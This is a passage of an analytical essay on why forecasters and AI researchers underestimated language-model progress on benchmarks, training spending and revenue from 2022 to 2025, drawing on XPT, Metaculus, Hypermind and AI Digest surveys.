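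MATH's reputation for difficulty may also have misled people. A commenter on the Planned Obsolescence post who had looked through the problems thought that many, perhaps most, needed only a routine calculation. The computer science students who scored between 40% and 90% had one hour to solve 20 problems by hand, so their scores partly reflected speed. A forecaster who read only that good students got half the answers wrong would have thought the test was harder than the one the models took.

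This explanation fits MMLU much less well. GPT-3 had scored 44% on it when most models scored near chance, so forecasters could see that larger models did better. The crowd's forecast for June 2022 was still ten points too low. The flat start accounts for the largest single miss, but something else must have made people cautious about a test on which scores were already rising.

### Spending on training

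Forecasts may have been too slow partly because forecasters expected companies to stop increasing their budgets. If scaling improves models, that expectation implies slower progress. The organisers of the XPT asked participants how much the most expensive training run would cost in 2024, 2030 and 2050, and Hadshar (2023) reports the answers in *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*. In the table below, the forecast for 2030 and the one by Ajeya Cotra come from Planned Obsolescence.

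| Forecaster | Forecast made | Year forecast | Costliest training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters (median) | By October 2022 | 2024 | $35 million |
| XPT experts (median) | By October 2022 | 2024 | $60 million |
| Both XPT groups | By October 2022 | 2030 | About $100–180 million |
| Cotra | 2023 | 2025 | Probably over $1 billion |

The research group Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-4 had cost about $50 million to train by August 2022. Hadshar points out that, if so, the superforecasters' figure for 2024 was too low before they had finished forecasting. Nobody outside OpenAI could have known this. Collier estimates that GPT-4 cost over $100 million, which would mean OpenAI had reached the low end of the 2030 forecast eight years early.

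Cotra's own forecast is harder to grade because companies rarely publish what a training run costs, and the figure depends on whether one counts failed attempts and salaries. But she forecast a tenfold to twentyfold increase over GPT-4's cost in about three years, while the XPT's participants expected a smaller increase over the whole decade. If the lower XPT figures belong to the superforecasters and the higher ones to the experts, both groups expected costs to grow by about 20% a year between 2024 and 2030. Epoch AI, extrapolating from past training runs, assumed between 34% and 91% a year. At those rates, a run that cost $35 million in 2024 would cost between about $200 million and $1.7 billion in 2030.

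The participants gave plausible written reasons for their forecasts. Hadshar quotes one team that thought costs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years, and another that noticed Meta and Google cutting their budgets. The second team also expected a shortage of text to keep models small, and predicted that GPT-4 would not be much larger than Chinchilla, DeepMind's model of early 2022. One forecaster wondered whether the recent spending had just been "researchers showing off". Another team had checked an older trend in spending, which implied that the largest experiment of 2021 should have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion. GPT-3 had cost $4.6 million, so the older trend had overestimated spending by a factor of at least forty, which gave the team some reason to distrust another extrapolation.

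Discussion apparently made the experts' forecasts worse. Another commenter on the Planned Obsolescence post, who had gone through the tournament's full report, said the experts started with much higher spending forecasts and lowered them after talking to the others. The superforecasters raised theirs only slightly.

Errors of this size matter a great deal in a model of AI progress. Epoch AI's model extrapolates scaling laws to estimate when AI could transform the economy, and with Epoch AI's own inputs the median date is 2036. Hadshar replaced the inputs for spending and algorithmic improvement with the XPT's forecasts. The median moved to 2052 with the experts' numbers and to 2065 with the superforecasters', and spending growth made the largest difference. These results depend on the model being sound, which most XPT participants would probably have denied, and on small samples, since only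 14 to 19 experts answered these questions.

But low expectations of spending can't explain much of the forecasting error in 2022. Volunteers on Metaculus overestimated how much computing power the largest training run would use by early 2023, but still underestimated benchmark scores. Minerva also needed little extra spending, because it was built on PaLM, which Google had already trained. Underestimating spending mainly affected the forecasts for 2024 and later. Someone who thought in October 2022 that training budgets had nearly stopped growing had good reason to expect little further improvement in the models.

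### Effort and rewards

Many forecasters may not have tried very hard. AI researchers answered surveys quickly and for no reward, and Hypermind paid its entrants little. In hallway conversations, experts had seemed to Steinhardt to expect slow progress, but they did fairly well in the XPT, where they wrote down numbers and could win money.

The XPT gave forecasters far better conditions than a survey. As Hadshar describes in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, participants worked in teams, revised their forecasts in stages and could win prizes for well-argued explanations. Forecasts about dates as distant as 2100 can't be checked in time to reward participants, so for those questions the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what another skilled group will say.

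After the tournament, the organisers surveyed participants without offering rewards or having them work in teams. Superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance that AI would be "transformative" by 2070, which the organisers defined as the world economy growing to more than 15% above its previous peak within a year. They gave a 3% chance of growth that fast by 2100, for any reason. The experts' answers were 16% and 10%. Both pairs are inconsistent, because growth that fast by 2070 would also count towards the 2100 forecast. Evidently even people selected for careful forecasting give inconsistent answers when they aren't rewarded for comparing them, much as the AI researchers did when they estimated when tasks and occupations would be automated.

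However, inconsistency alone doesn't explain why forecasts were too slow, because careless people should guess too high about as often as too low unless something biases them all in the same direction. Better conditions didn't remove the error either. The XPT's superforecasters had four months and money at stake, but on average they still gave less than a 10% chance to the results AI later achieved on four tests. Samotsvety, which Steinhardt had hired separately, predicted slower progress on MATH than Hypermind's poorly paid crowd did.

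More discussion did not necessarily help. Over the tournament, the standard deviation of the superforecasters' median dates for advanced AI fell by 38%, while it rose by 35% among the nine AI specialists who answered the same question. The superforecasters converged on 2060, and the specialists' median was 2046. One commenter on Planned Obsolescence saw groupthink in the superforecasters' answers on spending, and suggested that members of such a group learn to defer to each other because the others are usually right. It is equally possible that they had heard good arguments.

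Pay and effort probably make forecasts more coherent, and they may explain part of the gap between Hypermind and Metaculus. But there is little evidence that they would have kept forecasters from underestimating progress.

### Habits learned on other questions

Superforecasters had good reason to expect little change, because that is the right forecast on most questions. Across all the settled questions in the XPT, individual participants did not beat assuming no change or extending the trend. Taking the median of all forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The median still did no better than extending the trend, and there was only weak evidence that it beat assuming no change.

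Political forecasting has a similar history. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) reviews Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, a study of specialists' one-, three- and five-year forecasts from the late twentieth century. The specialists had trouble beating simple extrapolation from past frequencies when predicting leadership changes, policy changes and the state of the economy. They also struggled to outperform experts from other fields.

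The way organisers choose superforecasters may strengthen the habit of distrusting dramatic stories. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes them as people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency, or who did very well on Good Judgment Open, a website for geopolitical forecasts. If nine in ten questions in such a tournament end without the dramatic event that people are discussing, forecasters who distrust dramatic stories will tend to rank near the top. They deserve their rankings, but they have not been tested much on subjects where the dramatic event usually happens.

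Forecasts of algorithmic progress show this habit. The organisers asked how much more efficiently a system could learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, than AlexNet had in 2012. By May 2019 the improvement was 44-fold, or a tenfold gain roughly every four and a quarter years. Hadshar quotes a team that calculated that the same pace would bring a 382-fold improvement over AlexNet by 2024. Other participants replied that such rates are hard to sustain and usually revert to the mean. The superforecasters' final 90% range implied growth of between 0.09 and 0.2 factors of ten a year. The historical rate was about 0.23, so their range excluded a continuation of that trend, and the experts' range only just included it.

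On this question, the superforecasters would have been closer to the historical rate if they had followed the trend rule that beat them elsewhere. That rule doesn't always work, though. Steinhardt's July 2022 forecast for MATH came close because he assumed that progress would slow, and extending the trend would have made it far too high.

Past failures of AI forecasts also influenced forecasters. Hadshar's list of arguments for late dates from the XPT includes the poor record of predictions about advanced AI in general and an alleged optimistic bias on Metaculus. Both are reasonable to consider, but relying on them means counting the same past failures against every new forecast, including those for which the evidence had improved.

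The superforecasters' record on climate technology is hard to reconcile with a general preference for the status quo. They expected machines to remove about 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually removed. Habits from geopolitical tournaments also can't explain why machine-learning researchers, who had never entered one, underestimated the pace of AI progress too. Such habits are most convincing as an explanation for why superforecasters underestimated it more than the experts in the same tournament, who had access to the same arguments.

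### Questions nobody asked

The people who wrote the survey questions are partly responsible for the failure. Pollsters didn't ask the public when a machine would write or converse well, and AI Impacts asked whether a task would be feasible, not whether millions of people would soon be using a program for it. Respondents who foresaw these developments couldn't have shown it in their answers.

Cotra wrote in 2023 that forecasters needed to get good at predicting what language models would do "in the real world, not just on benchmarks". A commenter on Planned Obsolescence asked how, arguing that nobody understands clearly enough what many mental abilities consist of, so forecasters may have only their intuition about what models have managed so far. Benchmarks are popular with forecasters partly because they avoid this difficulty. A question about the MATH record has a definite answer, whereas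 forecasters would have to define "useful" before they could predict whether people will find a chatbot useful.

There are almost no forecasts of ChatGPT's audience to grade because forecasters weren't asked for them. But investors and commentators, who could write about whatever they liked in 2022, didn't predict a general chatbot with a hundred million users either. Missing questions also can't explain the slow forecasts of AI's abilities, since AI Impacts described several things ChatGPT would do, in some detail, and researchers put them between four and ten years away.

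### Forecasts made since 2023

If these errors came from lasting habits, later forecasts should show them too. In the winter of 2024–2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers and followers to forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025, and 421 responded. The results below come from Epoch AI's review. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, scaled so that 1 is the level human experts reached. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software repairs, and OSWorld of everyday computer tasks. Respondents could also give 80% intervals, and the last column shows how many of these intervals contained the result.

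| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Result | Intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
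| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The five benchmark forecasts were very different from those of 2021. Forecasters expected scores to rise steeply, and on three of the five tests they were close. Across the five, an average of 81% of the intervals contained the result, almost exactly what calibrated forecasters should achieve. Yet not all respondents took great care, since some forecast RE-Bench scores above the theoretical maximum of about 1.82.

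Respondents again underestimated progress on Cybench, which tests skill at breaking into computers. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations they wrote and found that many argued that the test was hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected companies to keep quiet about good results because they would invite scrutiny. Respondents did not underestimate progress on every test, since their forecast for SWE-bench Verified was seven points too high.

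As with MATH, early forecasts for FrontierMath were too low. The best score was 2% when the survey opened. Within a few weeks, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored about 25% in the company's own tests. The median forecast made before the announcement, when people had seen only low scores, was about 30% below the eventual result. The median forecast made afterwards was about 10% above it.

Revenue forecasts were again the least accurate. Respondents started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion, which included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI recalculated with a better figure of $6.4 billion and found that the forecasts would still have been too low. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, which would have brought it from $6.4 billion to at most $19.2 billion, but it grew nearly fivefold. Public concern about technology, by contrast, grew much less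 than respondents expected.

These respondents were far from typical. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and most who worked on AI had done so for five years or less. Their success therefore doesn't show that AI researchers in general had learned to forecast. But it doesn't seem to be due simply to enthusiasm about AI, because those who expected such machines by 2030 forecast the benchmarks no better than the others.

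Better-established experts may still be underestimating the pace of AI progress. Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing panel that includes highly cited AI scientists, well-known economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists, alongside superforecasters. In a 2026 post on the future of AI research, the institute said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Forecasts in 2022 were also too low, and everybody has since had three years to watch the models improve.

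The panel's long-range dates can't be graded yet. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. In the XPT, superforecasters had put advanced AI 14 years later than experts did. The definitions differ, so the dates aren't comparable across the two studies, but superforecasters no longer appear to expect later dates than experts.

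Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects to the institute's February 2026 summary of the panel's opinions on when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting. The company says that "bullish" is the wrong word for the panel's answers and that the full report is more nuanced. Its business depends on superforecasters, so it has an interest in the dispute, but its complaint is a good reason to rely on the panel's numbers rather than on anyone's description of them.

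### Whether one surprise can show a bias

A sceptic could say that forecasters had no bias to explain, and that language models happened to improve unusually fast in 2022. One such surprise would make dozens of forecasts look too slow at once, because the same few models set the records and met the milestones. If the models had disappointed instead, people would now be explaining why forecasters were too optimistic.

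The objection is right that the number of misses shows very little, but bad luck can't explain forecasts that were already wrong when people made them. In 2022, researchers predicted that AI was five years away from a poker victory it had achieved three years earlier. Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU in July 2022 was lower than the score already possible by combining two existing models.

AI progress also surprised forecasters more than once. About half of the benchmark results in Metaculus's earlier tournament fell in the top quarter of the crowd's forecasts, and those tests had little to do with Minerva or ChatGPT. In 2025, AI reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad, to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and AI companies' revenue far exceeded most forecasts for that year. If four independent results were each equally likely to land above or below the forecast,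 all four would land above it one time in sixteen. This pattern is suggestive at best, because people remember surprises better than forecasts that came true.

Some forecasts missed in the other direction, which limits what kind of bias could explain the slow ones. In 2016, researchers were too early in predicting when machines would win at StarCraft and fold laundry. Metaculus forecasters overestimated computing power, and the AI Digest's respondents overestimated public alarm. None of these forecasts concerned what language models could do or what people would pay for them, the two subjects on which forecasters have most often been too slow.
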